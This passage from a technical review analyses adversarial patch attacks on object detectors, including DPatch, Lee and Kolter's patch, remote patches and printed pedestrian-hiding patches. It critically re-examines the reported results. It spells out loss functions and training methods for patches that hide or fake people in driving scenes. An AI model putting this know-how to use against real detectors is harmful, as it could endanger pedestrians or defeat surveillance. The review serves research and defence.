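Li and colleagues similarly argue that TPS is less effective against two-stage detectors because the second stage corrects the boxes, but their figures do not support this. Averaged over the models, TPS removed about 29% of mAP in two-stage detectors and 30% in one-stage detectors, even though the attack could change pixels almost twice as much in the one-stage group. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack, partly because their features have smaller receptive fields. The faint patches do not fit that pattern either, at least when they target the first stage.

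Combining TPC and TPS had little benefit over using TPC alone. The scores were within three points of each other on all 13 detectors, even on YOLOv2, where TPS alone did better than the pair (26.9 against 35.3). Li and colleagues suggest that the pair reaches the distortion limit sooner. The exponential in TPS may also explain the result. Once the summed box error reaches 5, the factor exp(−5) is 0.007, so the gradient of TPS is tiny compared with that of TPC. This does no harm when TPS is the only loss, because the attack rescales every step to the same length.

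### Distance, object size and spacing

Li and colleagues attacked the five versions of Faster R-CNN with TPC, TPS and both, placing patches at distances from 0 to 1 times the object's longest side (up to 200 pixels away for a pedestrian 200 pixels high). The damage gradually decreased with distance, which fits the weaker influence of pixels far from the centre of a receptive field. In one photograph, the ResNet152 version missed a person when the patches were 0.2 of a side away but detected the person again as the distance grew towards 0.6. The corner patches of Saha and colleagues worked from farther away, but they could change each pixel by any amount.

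Object size made a larger difference. Li and colleagues split the objects into four groups by size and measured mAP at 0.5 before and after the attack.

| Faster R-CNN version | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 19.5 → 4.4 | 29.2 → 6.1 | 35.5 → 17.4 | 64.1 → 60.7 |
| ResNet50 | 20.1 → 2.7 | 29.6 → 6.2 | 39.5 → 14.2 | 70.4 → 64.3 |
| ResNet101 | 18.3 → 3.7 | 32.3 → 6.6 | 39.1 → 9.1 | 68.9 → 47.6 |
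| ResNet152 | 20.0 → 4.6 | 30.8 → 7.7 | 41.7 → 11.1 | 72.0 → 43.2 |

The ResNet50 version lost 87% of its mAP on the smallest objects and 9% on the largest. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the network's filters, which take in more of the surroundings when the object is small. The growth rule probably contributes too, since a strip 10 pixels wide is much larger relative to a pedestrian 40 pixels high than to one 400 pixels high. The pedestrians closest to a car, for whom it has to brake soonest, fill more of the image and are harder to hide in this way.

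The last of these tests was on object spacing. The attack used three patches per object in images where objects were far apart (a mean distance of 0.55 of the image's shorter side) and 1.22 where they were close together (0.09). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that one patch can affect several objects whose receptive fields overlap. That is plausible, but the grouping rule could produce these figures by itself. The algorithm starts with three patches per group, so an isolated object gets three and a pair gets 1.5 each. A better test would remove patches one at a time until the attack failed.

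### Transfer to other detectors

The patches had little effect on detectors other than the one used to compute them. The ResNet101 version of Faster R-CNN scored 66.0 without an attack and 36.2 with its own patches. It scored 62.0 with patches from the ResNet50 version, 59.5 with those from ResNet152, and 63.0 with those from VGG16. The largest drop caused by another detector's patches was from 46.6 to 39.9, for YOLOv2 with patches from YOLOv3. Patches transferred between one-stage and two-stage detectors never lowered the score by more than 2.1 points.

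Faint changes to whole images sometimes transfer better. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) altered every pixel by up to about 8 steps out of 255. Changes computed on one version of SSD lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 35.98, but changes computed on Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of a second version of SSD only from 76.11 to 75.80.

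An attacker who uses the method of Li and colleagues needs a copy of the target detector, the exact image the detector will receive, and a way to alter that image before it arrives. Li and colleagues tested each patch only on the image it was fitted to, so their results don't show whether a patch would work on other images.

### The test with false people

To create false pedestrians, Li and colleagues fixed c′ in FPC to the class "person". They were considering traffic monitoring, where a stream of false pedestrians would make the system hard to trust. In one photograph in their paper, SSD with VGG16 detected many false people in the background. The only other result they give for this attack is mAP at a threshold of 0.5.

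| Detector | No change | "Person" attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ResNet50 | 46.6 | 44.7 | 1.9 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 1.9 |
| RFB, ResNet50 | 48.9 | 45.9 | 3.0 |
| RFB, VGG16 | 48.3 | 43.9 | 4.4 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 46.6 | 38.7 | 7.9 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 | 44.8 | 4.2 |
| FSSD, ResNet50 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 2.3 |
| FSSD, VGG16 | 54.0 | 47.5 | 6.5 |

The average loss was about 8% of the original mAP when the attack had to create objects of a chosen class, and about 38% when it could create objects of any class. Li and colleagues conclude that creating a chosen class is harder, but the comparison cannot support this.

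A false detection of a person lowers only the AP for people, which is one of the 80 values that mAP averages on COCO. Even a fall in that AP from 100 to 0 would lower mAP by only 100 / 80 = 1.25 points. Suppose a detector finds all 100 people in a test set without error, and an attack then adds 100 false detections of people, each with a higher score than any real person. Half of the reported people are now false and the AP for people drops from 100 to 50, but mAP drops by only 0.6 points. An attack that spreads its false objects over all 80 classes can lower every AP.

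*BadDet* (2022), a paper on attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a detector during training, also notes that a large change in one class has little influence on overall mAP.

All eight detectors in the table lost more than 1.25 points, the most that one class out of 80 can account for. SSD with ResNet50 lost 1.9, so at least 0.65 points must come from the other 79 classes. That could be an ordinary disturbance, since random noise alone moved some detectors by more than a point. The remainders for YOLOv2 and for FSSD with VGG16 are far too large for that. For YOLOv2 the remainder is at least 6.65 points, which means that the other classes lost an average of at least 6.7 points of AP each. The patches may have weakened the detection of real objects nearby, or created false objects of other classes as a side effect. Telling which would require separate AP values for each class.

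A later paper, *Phantom Sponges* (2022), describes a faint change to the whole image that makes a detector report a large number of false objects, and reports that the attacker can target any class without weakening the attack. When the attacker chose no class, most of the false objects were people and chairs. The paper attributes this to the COCO training images, in which people are the most common class. A creation attack on a detector trained on COCO may therefore produce false pedestrians even when the attacker does not target them. This fits the opening example from Li and colleagues, in which an attack with no chosen class produced a false television with a score of 0.975 and a false person with a score of 0.780.

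Li and colleagues report no count of false people, with or without the patch.

### Counting false detections directly

*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) shows that, even without an attack, mAP can rise despite a large increase in low-scoring false detections. Lowering the confidence threshold of a Faster R-CNN model from 0.5 to 0.05 increased false detections on 5,000 COCO images from 20,444 to 130,009, yet mAP rose from 37.4 to 39.0 because the extra boxes included some real objects.

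Attacks with opposite effects can also produce nearly the same mAP. Chow and colleagues made faint changes to whole images that caused YOLOv3 to report nothing in one test and many false objects in another. The first attack lowered mAP from 83.43 to 0.32, and the second lowered it to 0.25.

Chow and colleagues therefore defined a separate attack success rate for creation, which is the share of images in which the detector reports more objects than before. The measure is direct but coarse. A single extra box makes an image a success, while an image counts as a failure if the attack hides three people and creates three false ones. They also plotted the number of reported objects at every confidence threshold, which shows whether the detector would still report the false objects at a stricter setting.

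Two studies counted errors caused by patches in scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) attacked Faster R-CNN with visible patches on 165 images, using 100 gradient steps. It counted only boxes with a confidence above 0.5.

| Measure | No attack | Patch |
|---|---|---|
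| mAP | 44.67 | 19.33 |
| False detections per image | 0.81 | 7.2 |
| Real objects missed | 43.72% | 44.89% |

The patch cut mAP by more than half, but the detector still found almost as many real objects as before. The drop in mAP therefore doesn't mean that the patch hid half of the objects. In a car, the patch would cause needless braking far more often than a collision with an unseen pedestrian.

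Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested faint patches in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, so their study is the closer successor to the work of Li and colleagues. They built 20 street scenes in CARLA, each with a painting on a rectangular surface, and altered the painting slightly. The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained to find only vehicles and pedestrians. The attack raised the detector's training loss without aiming at any particular kind of error.

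| Largest change per pixel value | False detections on background | Missed objects | AP at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered painting | 15 | 306 | 43.29 |
| 2 out of 255 | 44 | 342 | 33.20 |
| 4 out of 255 | 86 | 391 | 17.12 |
| 8 out of 255 | 110 | 436 | 4.22 |
| No limit | 157 | 476 | 0.00 |

With a limit of 8, false detections rose from an average of 0.75 to 5.5 per image, and missed objects from about 15 to 22. A faint patch can therefore cause both kinds of error, as Li and colleagues had intended. Xu and colleagues attribute the AP of zero in the last row to false detections so confident that they overwhelmed the real objects. The counts combine vehicles and pedestrians, so the number of false detections of people is unknown. Vehicles and trees could stand partly in front of the painting, so the patch may have touched the boxes of some real objects.

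Misses rose clearly in this study and hardly at all in Feng and colleagues' study. The two studies used different attack settings and different rules for counting a miss, so comparing their results cannot show which kind of patch hides objects better.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether a faint pattern still works outside the image file. They used a simulator whose lighting and materials distort a surface much as a printer and camera would. When they computed a patch without accounting for this distortion, AP fell only to 38.73, even with no limit on the pixel changes. Their method renders the full scene at every step and runs the detector on the result, so the loss includes all the distortions. The simulator provides no gradient, so the method computes one by treating the rendering as a simple change of perspective. With this method, a patch that changed pixel values by at most 2 out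 of 255 lowered AP more than the unlimited patch computed without it.

A small test with real prints supports this. Xu and colleagues printed six pictures, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier, which recognised five. An ordinary attack, with changes limited to 4 out of 255, reduced that to three. When they printed and photographed the pictures after each of 12 steps and used the photographs to guide the next step, the classifier recognised none. The test shows that a faint signal can survive printing and photographing if the attacker can keep correcting for their effects. It doesn't show that a faint poster can hide a pedestrian, because the changes covered each picture completely and the target was a classifier. Xu and colleagues left robustness to changing surroundings for future work.

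## Visible patches that work across images

Each of Li and colleagues' faint patches is made for one image, so the attacker has to know exactly what the detector will receive. Someone who puts up a poster in a street cannot know that, so they need a universal patch, a single fixed pattern that works in images the attacker has never seen. Researchers have mostly made universal patches visible.

### Averaging gradients over many images

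To train a universal patch, the attacker takes the same kind of gradient step as before, but averages the gradient over a batch of images:

p ← p − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∂L(A(p, xᵢ, tᵢ)) / ∂p

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and A transforms patch p by a random tᵢ and pastes it into image xᵢ. As before, η is the step size and L is low when the attack succeeds. The next step uses new images and transformations. When training ends, the attacker freezes the pattern and needs no further access to the detector.

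When gradients are averaged across images, only changes that help in most of the images build up over time. Suppose the gradients for one pixel value in four images are +4, +3, −5 and +2. Four per-image patches could each follow their own gradient, lowering the value in three images and raising it in the fourth. A universal patch follows the average, +1, so it lowers the value slightly in all four, which weakens the attack on the fourth image. Per-image attacks are therefore generally stronger, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but a universal patch is the greater threat because it doesn't have to be recomputed for each image.

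Optimizing a patch over random transformations is called expectation over transformation (EoT), the technique Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker. *AdvScene* (2026) lists rotation, scaling, translation, perspective and brightness as typical choices. The gradient has to pass back through each transformation. If one halves the patch's width and height, each pixel in the image blends about four patch pixels, and each of those four receives a quarter of the image pixel's gradient. If one darkens the patch to 40%, the gradient also shrinks to 40%. Because the transformations vary, a detail that helps at only one size or angle averages out, as does a detail that helps in only one image.

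### DPatch, a patch as the only labelled object

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, first pasted the toaster sticker into a photograph and found that Faster R-CNN still detected every object. They attributed this to the roughly 20,000 regions that the detector scores, far more than the sticker can affect.

Liu and colleagues made their own patch, DPatch, by adapting the way detectors are trained. Ordinarily, each training image comes with a list of the objects in it, and the training loss measures how far the detector's output is from that list. Liu and colleagues replaced the list with a single entry, the box around the patch and a class of their choice, such as "tv". They then kept the network fixed and changed the patch's pixels to lower the loss. A detector that matched this false list perfectly would report a television in the corner and nothing else.

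This is the targeted version. For the untargeted version, their formula maximises the loss on the real objects, but they describe training with the patch again as the only entry, with 0 in place of a class label.

The DPatch experiments used PASCAL VOC 2007 and patches of 20 × 20 or 40 × 40 pixels, usually placed in the top-left corner and trained for up to about 200,000 steps. The last row of the table gives results for patches trained on the other detector.

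| Patch | Faster R-CNN, mAP | Faster R-CNN, person AP | YOLO, mAP | YOLO, person AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 78.60 | 65.70 | 65.90 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 1.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 9.09 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| From the other detector | 1.72 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Some of these averages are unreliable. The paper's text reports 0 for the untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN, but the 20 class values in its table average 2.90. For the untargeted attack on YOLO, the table lists an mAP of 0.00, but the class values average 3.4. Where the paper reports 0.98, the class values average 1.4. Even with these higher averages, every patch removed nearly all of the detector's accuracy.

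False positives alone cannot explain these results, although *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) attributes the success of such attacks to a conspicuous patch that produces them. The targeted patch for Faster R-CNN had the class "tv", and a false television detection lowers only the AP for televisions, yet the AP for people fell from 78.60 to 9.09. The 11-point scoring of VOC 2007 gives 9.09, one eleventh of 100, when a detector's most confident person detections are correct but it finds fewer than a tenth of the people. The patch must have suppressed detections of real people far from the corner, or changed their labels.

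Liu and colleagues also measured where the detectors placed their candidate regions. Adding the patch made the regions, which had been spread over the image, gather in the corner where the patch lay.

The patch's class affected mAP more than its size did. After 200,000 steps, patches with the classes "cow" and "tv" left Faster R-CNN with an mAP below 1, while "bike" left it with 24.72 and "boat" with 33.50. Enlarging the "cow" patch from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80 pixels lowered mAP only from 0.38 to 0.29.

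Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack because patches trained on one detector also worked on another, but the training is white-box, since it needs a detector's gradients. Surprisingly, the patch from Faster R-CNN did more damage to YOLO than YOLO's own targeted patch, whereas the faint patches of Li and colleagues hardly transferred between one-stage and two-stage detectors. DPatch transferred less well to detectors trained on different data. Patches trained on COCO left the two VOC detectors with 28.00 and 24.34.

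### Lee and Kolter's objections

*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) identified a serious flaw in these experiments. Liu and colleagues had never clipped the patch's pixel values to the range an image can hold. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, training could push a value to 5 or −3, which no image file can store and no printer can print. The first layer of the network multiplies each value by a weight, so a value of 5 contributes five times as much as pure white could.

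This may also explain why DPatch transferred so well, since extreme values could disrupt almost any network. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) later made a patch with Lee and Kolter's method and described it in *Breaking the Illusion* as specific to the detector it was trained on.

The second objection is that the loss may do little to suppress the other detections. The false list contains one object, which lies in one grid cell, so most of the loss is eliminated once the detector recognises the patch. The boxes and class labels of the pedestrians it also reports add nothing to the loss, because the list has no entries to compare them with. Only their objectness scores add to it, and this penalty can be tiny. If YOLOv3 gives five pedestrians an objectness of 0.9 each, the usual penalty for an object that should not be there is −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.3, or 11.5 for all five. If the loss is averaged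 over the 10,647 candidate boxes of a 416 × 416 image, they add only 0.001. Lee and Kolter only suspect this explanation, but they did observe that detectors often recognised DPatch with high confidence and went on detecting everything else.

Their alternative keeps the true list of objects and maximises the loss on it:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(∂J/∂p))

J is the detector's training loss for the real objects, and α is the step size. The sign function moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Every grid cell with a real object now contributes to J, which grows most when the detector misses all the objects. This is the objective in Liu and colleagues' untargeted formula, so the dispute is about the training they describe.

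Lee and Kolter compared their patch with DPatch using YOLOv3 on COCO. They trained the patches for up to 300,000 iterations and kept the best of five random starts. In the first test, neither method clipped pixel values, and the patch was a 120 × 120 pixel square in the top-left corner. DPatch lowered mAP from 55.4 to 9.21, and their patch lowered it to 0.25.

In the second test, both methods clipped the pixels and used EoT. The patch varied from 80 to 120 pixels in width, rotated by up to 10 degrees, changed in brightness by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6, and could appear anywhere in the image.

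| Confidence threshold | mAP without patch | DPatch, valid pixels | Lee and Kolter, valid pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

Both patches are weaker here than in the first test, but the two tests also differ in placement and transformations, so clipping may not explain the whole drop. Comparing the columns is fairer because both methods were tested under the same conditions. At the lowest threshold, DPatch lowered the detector's score by 15.8 points and Lee and Kolter's patch lowered it by 41.6.

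People were relatively hard to hide. At a threshold of 0.5, the default for live detection, "person" had the highest remaining AP of all 80 classes, at 23.06, compared with an average of 7.2.

The table overstates how well the patches work from the background. Lee and Kolter placed them at random, so some must have covered the objects they were supposed to hide from a distance. They remark that the clipped DPatch did only slightly better than a random image. Saha and colleagues found that random noise in the corner had no effect, so much of the clipped DPatch's 15.8 points probably came from covering objects.

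False detections of the patch may also have contributed. The trained pattern contained zebra stripes, and "zebra" had the lowest AP of any class at the threshold of 0.001, at 1.27. Without a patch, no class scored below 10.23. A detector that repeatedly reported the patch as a zebra would score a low AP for that class even if it found every real zebra. Saha and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the patch off the objects and removing false detections that overlapped it.

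Lee and Kolter wrote that the patch could go anywhere in the image, though they noticed in a webcam demonstration that its influence weakened with distance. Schack and colleagues measured this digitally by pasting their copy of the patch into different parts of an indoor scene and recording YOLOv3's confidence score for a tennis racket. The patch stopped working when its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. That distance depends on the size of the patch, the resolution and the object, so it isn't a general limit.

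### Position in training and the white-patch control

*Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) mainly studies how a patch's position during training affects its later strength. They attacked YOLOv3 on COCO images using a simpler loss, the average objectness over all the detector's candidate boxes. Minimizing this loss doesn't require a list of the real objects. It also discourages the detector from reporting the patch itself, whereas DPatch aims to make the detector report the patch.

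To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene, they ran the detector twice on every test image, once with the tuned patch and once with a plain white square of the same size in the same place. Their attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − aᵢ / wᵢ)

where N is the number of images, aᵢ is the number of objects detected in image i with the tuned patch, and wᵢ is the number detected with the white one. If the detector finds four objects beside the white square and one beside the tuned patch, the image scores 0.75. An object that the square hides completely is missing from both counts, so the attack gets no credit for it. Other colours in place of white made no significant difference.

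The white-square control does not rule out effects from the patch overlapping a pedestrian. If the patch covers a pedestrian's legs, the detector may still find the pedestrian behind a white square but not behind a tuned patch, and this counts as a success for the attack even though the patch lay inside the pedestrian's box. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not require the patch to stay off the objects, and their fixed position was the centre of the image, where objects are common. The measure also compares only total detections, so a patch that hides four people and creates four false ones scores 0.

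In a preliminary test of patch size on eight images, patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels stayed at or below 50%, while a 100 × 100 patch, covering 5.78% of the image, exceeded 90%. They used the larger size to compare three ways of placing the patch during training: always in the centre, in a window that starts at the centre and grows, or at random over the whole image. They also tested whether varying the position between the images of a batch helps.

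| Placement in training | ASR, same position within a batch | ASR, varied within a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the centre | 18.2% | – |
| Growing window | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Random | 72.1% | 73.5% |

The patch trained in the centre had an ASR of 95% at exactly that position, but shifting it by even one pixel reduced this to about 18%. The likely reason is that YOLOv3 shrinks its grid five times, each time computing outputs only at every second position. Moving the patch by one pixel changes which of its pixels line up with those positions, and a patch trained at only one alignment can depend on it completely. Training with random placement lowers the ASR by about 20 percentage points compared with the ideal case but produces a patch that an attacker could use.

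Varying positions within a batch probably matters much less. Pavlitskaya and colleagues recommend it, but the gain was at most 1.4 points, and repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 3.75 points.

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who concluded that location does not influence DPatch. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 25.14 with their fixed patch and 25.51 with their randomly placed one. But the random patch had also changed position during training, so the comparison shows that a patch can be trained to work in many positions, but not whether a patch trained in one position would still work in another.

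Pavlitskaya and colleagues also report an ASR of 56.1% that is easy to mistake for a camera result. Their printed patches at first failed to push any object below the confidence threshold, so they added EoT, with random changes of hue, brightness, saturation and contrast, rotations of up to 15 degrees, and sizes from 60 to 120 pixels. With EoT, random placement reached 56.1% and the growing window 35.8%. The paper presents these figures under the heading of real-world experiments and contrasts them with "the digital setting", but the only data it names for these runs are the 10,000 COCO training images, and it describes no set of photographs or video for measuring ASR. The 56.1% most likely comes from COCO images with simulated transformations, so it is not good evidence of how a printed patch performs.

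### False objects on the patch and away from it

A creation attack can make the detector report the patch itself as an object, or report an object somewhere else in the image. If the detector mistakes a poster on a wall for a pedestrian, the false pedestrian appears at the wall, where a car may have no reason to brake. A poster that causes the detector to report a pedestrian in the middle of the lane is more dangerous, but also much harder to make, because the poster's pixels lie outside the false pedestrian's box.

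In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) made patches of the easier kind. They wanted traffic-sign detectors to report a sign where a person would see only a company logo. They used a ready-made generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a logo. Their attack pastes the logo into a street image, runs the detector, and follows the gradient back through the detector and the generator to the list of numbers. It changes those numbers rather than the pixels, so the result still looks like a logo. The logos looked artificial without a second loss term, which keeps the numbers close to the normal distribution that the generator was built for.

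An attempt succeeded if, within 2,000 steps, the detector reported the logo as the chosen type of sign with confidence above 0.9 five times in a row. This happened in 67% of attempts on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 base network, 76% on one with Inception v2, and 5% on SSD. Random transformations raised the success rate by about 10%. Of the logos made for the ResNet-101 version, 64% also fooled the Inception version but only 17% fooled SSD.

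The logos still worked well when printed. Kotuliak and colleagues photographed nine of them, each 20 cm wide, from six positions. The two Faster R-CNN detectors recognised the logos made for them as signs in 34 of 36 photographs, with a confidence of at least 84%. Two ordinary logos caused no false detections. The tests did not include people, but they show that a false object at the patch's own position depends little on the surrounding scene, since each search had used only one background image.

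Mirsky (2021) attempted the harder kind in *IPatch* and named it a "remote adversarial patch". Most of his experiments attack segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. The attacker marks a target region, chooses a class for it, and trains the patch to make the model assign that class to the region. The loss ignores the rest of the image. A patch at the side of a street scene could make the model label an area in the middle of the road as pavement.

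Training over all positions at once sometimes failed, so Mirsky let the patch move only slightly at first and then widened the range one pixel at a time. In a test with 70,000 street images, this beat training on the full range by 35%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried nearly the same idea, a growing window, but it did worse than random placement. The results may differ because the tasks do. Almost any strong disturbance can lower objectness, whereas creating a chosen class at a chosen distant point requires a more specific pattern, which a gradual start may help the training find.

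In a preliminary test, Mirsky applied the method to YOLOv3 to make the detector report a person standing in the road, at the lower centre of the image. He trained a patch 60 to 70 pixels wide on 30,000 driving images for three days, moving it around the bottom-right quarter of the image. The loss used the product of objectness and the probability of "person" in the target cell. The attack succeeded 85% of the time at this size and 80% with patches 50 to 60 pixels wide.

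The attack worked on the coarsest of YOLOv3's three grids, which detects large objects. The two finer grids were much harder to attack, and Mirsky suggests that they rely less on distant context. A remote patch may therefore be better at making the detector report a large pedestrian, apparently close to the car, than a small, distant one. Li and colleagues, however, found that small objects were the easiest to hide.

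The 85% figure has the same weakness as the original DPatch results. The journal version, *IPatch* (2023), states that the experiments left pixel values unclipped to study how far a patch's influence can reach, and that a realistic attack would need clipping. The figure is evidence that YOLOv3 carries enough information across the image for a patch to create a false person detection at a distance. It remains open whether a patch with valid colours can send a strong enough signal, and the sharp drop in Lee and Kolter's second test is a reason for doubt.

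### Tests on newer detectors

The attacks above all targeted detectors from 2015 to 2018. Nguyen and colleagues compared 26 versions of older and newer detectors and found that the newer ones lost less accuracy under attack. They used EBAD, which computes faint changes to the whole image on several known detectors and then uses them to attack others. It may change each pixel value by up to 10 out of 255. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the original accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.5. GLIP and Grounding DINO are detectors that also learned from text paired with images.

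| Detector | Random noise | EBAD computed on two older detectors | EBAD computed on four older detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet, four sizes | 3.8–4.1 | 7.4–9.8 | 9.8–12.3 |
| GLIP, five versions | 1.9–4.1 | 4.3–9.1 | 6.3–13.6 |
| Grounding DINO, two versions | 2.5–2.9 | 4.1–5.8 | 6.1–9.1 |

The survey's text gives losses below 10% for RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO. This is true for the attack computed on two detectors but not for the one computed on four. The trend is clear for both attacks, though part of it may be due to the choice of source detectors, which were all older designs.

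Results with full access to the target need more cautious interpretation. When Nguyen and colleagues computed EBAD on DETR itself, DETR lost only 8% of its accuracy, and they count DETR among the more robust detectors. But *Corrupting Attention*, an attack designed for transformers, reduced DETR's mAP almost to zero with slightly smaller pixel changes, so the small loss under EBAD is mostly due to the weakness of that attack.

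None of these tests on newer detectors used a patch. The survey tested DPatch only on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with only 10 steps, and the patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 52.8 to 50.7. The survey also did not treat DPatch as a background attack, and Nguyen and colleagues remark that the patch works better where it lands on objects. For transformers, the corner patches that Lovisotto and colleagues tested on DETR are more relevant, because they removed most of the accuracy while leaving most of the image untouched.

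Recent patch research has focused on other placements. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* covers 13 patch attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images, but describes patch attacks as placing the patch on an object. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) adapts patch training to recent YOLO versions, which have no objectness score, by lowering the highest class score. The same change would suit a background patch, but the experiment places its patches inside the bounding boxes of the people to be hidden. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) attacks YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector YOLOS using only their output scores. It searches for both the patch's position and its pattern, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. Because the attack chooses the position, its success rates do not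 isolate the effect of a patch confined to the background.

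## Background patches compared with patches on the person

Most patches for hiding people go on the person. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed cardboard square, about 40 cm wide, that a person holds in front of the body. Earlier printed attacks on detectors targeted objects such as stop signs, which all look alike and have a fixed spot for a sticker. People vary in clothes, build and pose, so the patch has to work on people the attacker has never photographed.

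### Objectness, printability and smoothness

Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj, the highest objectness score in the image, is the loss that trains the patch to fool the detector. The other two losses help the pattern work after printing and filming. The non-printability score, L_nps, adds up the distance from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest colour a printer can produce. With colour values from 0 to 1, a pure green pixel (0, 1, 0) whose nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) adds √(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 0.37 to the score.

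The total variation, L_tv, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The loss is 0 for a plain surface, and each pixel of a black and white checkerboard adds √2. Minimising it therefore favours smooth patterns over fine noise, which a camera would blur.

To train the patch, Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, and pasted the patch into the centre of each box the detector drew around a person. They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise. Because the detector supplies the boxes, the method needs no hand-labelled images, so an attacker could train on footage from the target camera.

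They also tried lowering the class score, or the product of class score and objectness. The table shows how YOLOv2 performed on test images with a patch on every person. Recall is measured at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | AP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise | 94.02 | 87.14 |
| Lowers class score | 82.08 | 77.58 |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 42.8 | 39.31 |
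| Lowers objectness | 25.53 | 26.46 |

The first row is 100 because the detector's own output on the clean images served as the ground truth. The noise patch lowered recall by 13 points, so the tuned pattern accounts for about 61 of the 74 points that the best patch removed. But random noise had no effect in the corner tests by Saha and colleagues. A patch on the person always has the advantage of covering part of the body, which a distant background patch lacks.

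Lowering the class score tended to change the label instead of hiding the person. One of the patches trained on the product of the class and objectness scores looked like a teddy bear, which is one of the COCO classes. The objectness patch mostly failed when it was off-centre on the person. Thys and colleagues also found that position mattered when they filmed people holding a printed patch, but they give no success rate for those tests.

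### Two recent pedestrian attacks

Cao and colleagues adapted the on-person attack to driving scenes. Their loss for one image is

L = maxⱼ [oⱼ · sⱼ · IoU(bⱼ, b_max)]

where oⱼ is the objectness of candidate box bⱼ and sⱼ its score for "person". The maximum covers the ten boxes with the highest product of the two scores. The box b_max belongs to the largest person in the image, who is usually the closest to the car. Including IoU steers the attack towards boxes that fit this person well. IoU cannot do the job alone: when Cao and colleagues minimised only the overlap, it fell to about 0.6 and the detector still found the person.

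They trained each patch on one detector with INRIA images, half of which they padded to 1,920 × 1,920 pixels. Padding leaves a person the same size in pixels but reduces their share of the image, as in footage from a car. On seven driving datasets, the patches made other detectors completely miss at least one person in about 55% of images, on average. For three newer detectors (RT-DETRv2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11), the figure ranged from 34% to 52%, depending on the detector and the patch.

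They also tested the patch from a moving car. A pedestrian stood still with an A4 print on the chest while the car approached at about 7 km/h from 20 m away. YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian for 2.3 consecutive seconds, from just under 4 m away until contact. With the patch by Thys and colleagues, the longest miss lasted 0.4 seconds. The detector reliably found the pedestrian holding blank paper. This was a simple test with one pedestrian and one detector.

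Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combined three attack losses in a method called TriPatch. The first loss lowers the average confidence of the person boxes, the second lowers their overlap with real people, and the third is meant to disrupt NMS. Another term keeps the patch's colours and contrast in a printable range. On INRIA, when patches were tested on the detector they were trained on, mAP was 0.89 for YOLOv2, 7.42 for YOLOv8, 6.95 for YOLOv9 and 28.40 for Faster R-CNN. It was no higher than 45 for any combination of training and test detector.

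Yan and colleagues tested the attack physically with printed patches 24 cm wide, running 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. The attack was stronger at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, and stronger from the front than at 30 degrees to either side. They call 1.5 m far range, but most surveillance cameras and cars must detect people much farther away.

### How mAP can fall while the detector still finds the person

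A badly placed box can count as a miss even though a car would still brake for it. An attack can also split one box into several. For example, if two boxes cover the top 40% and the bottom 45% of a pedestrian, neither reaches the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, so the evaluation records one missed person and two false detections. If this is the only pedestrian, AP is 0.

Cao and colleagues argue that such cases make patch attacks look more dangerous than they are. They found fragmented boxes in their own failure cases, such as one box on the head and another over the patch and lower body. *DePatch* (2024), another on-person attack, also lists wrongly placed person boxes as a limitation.

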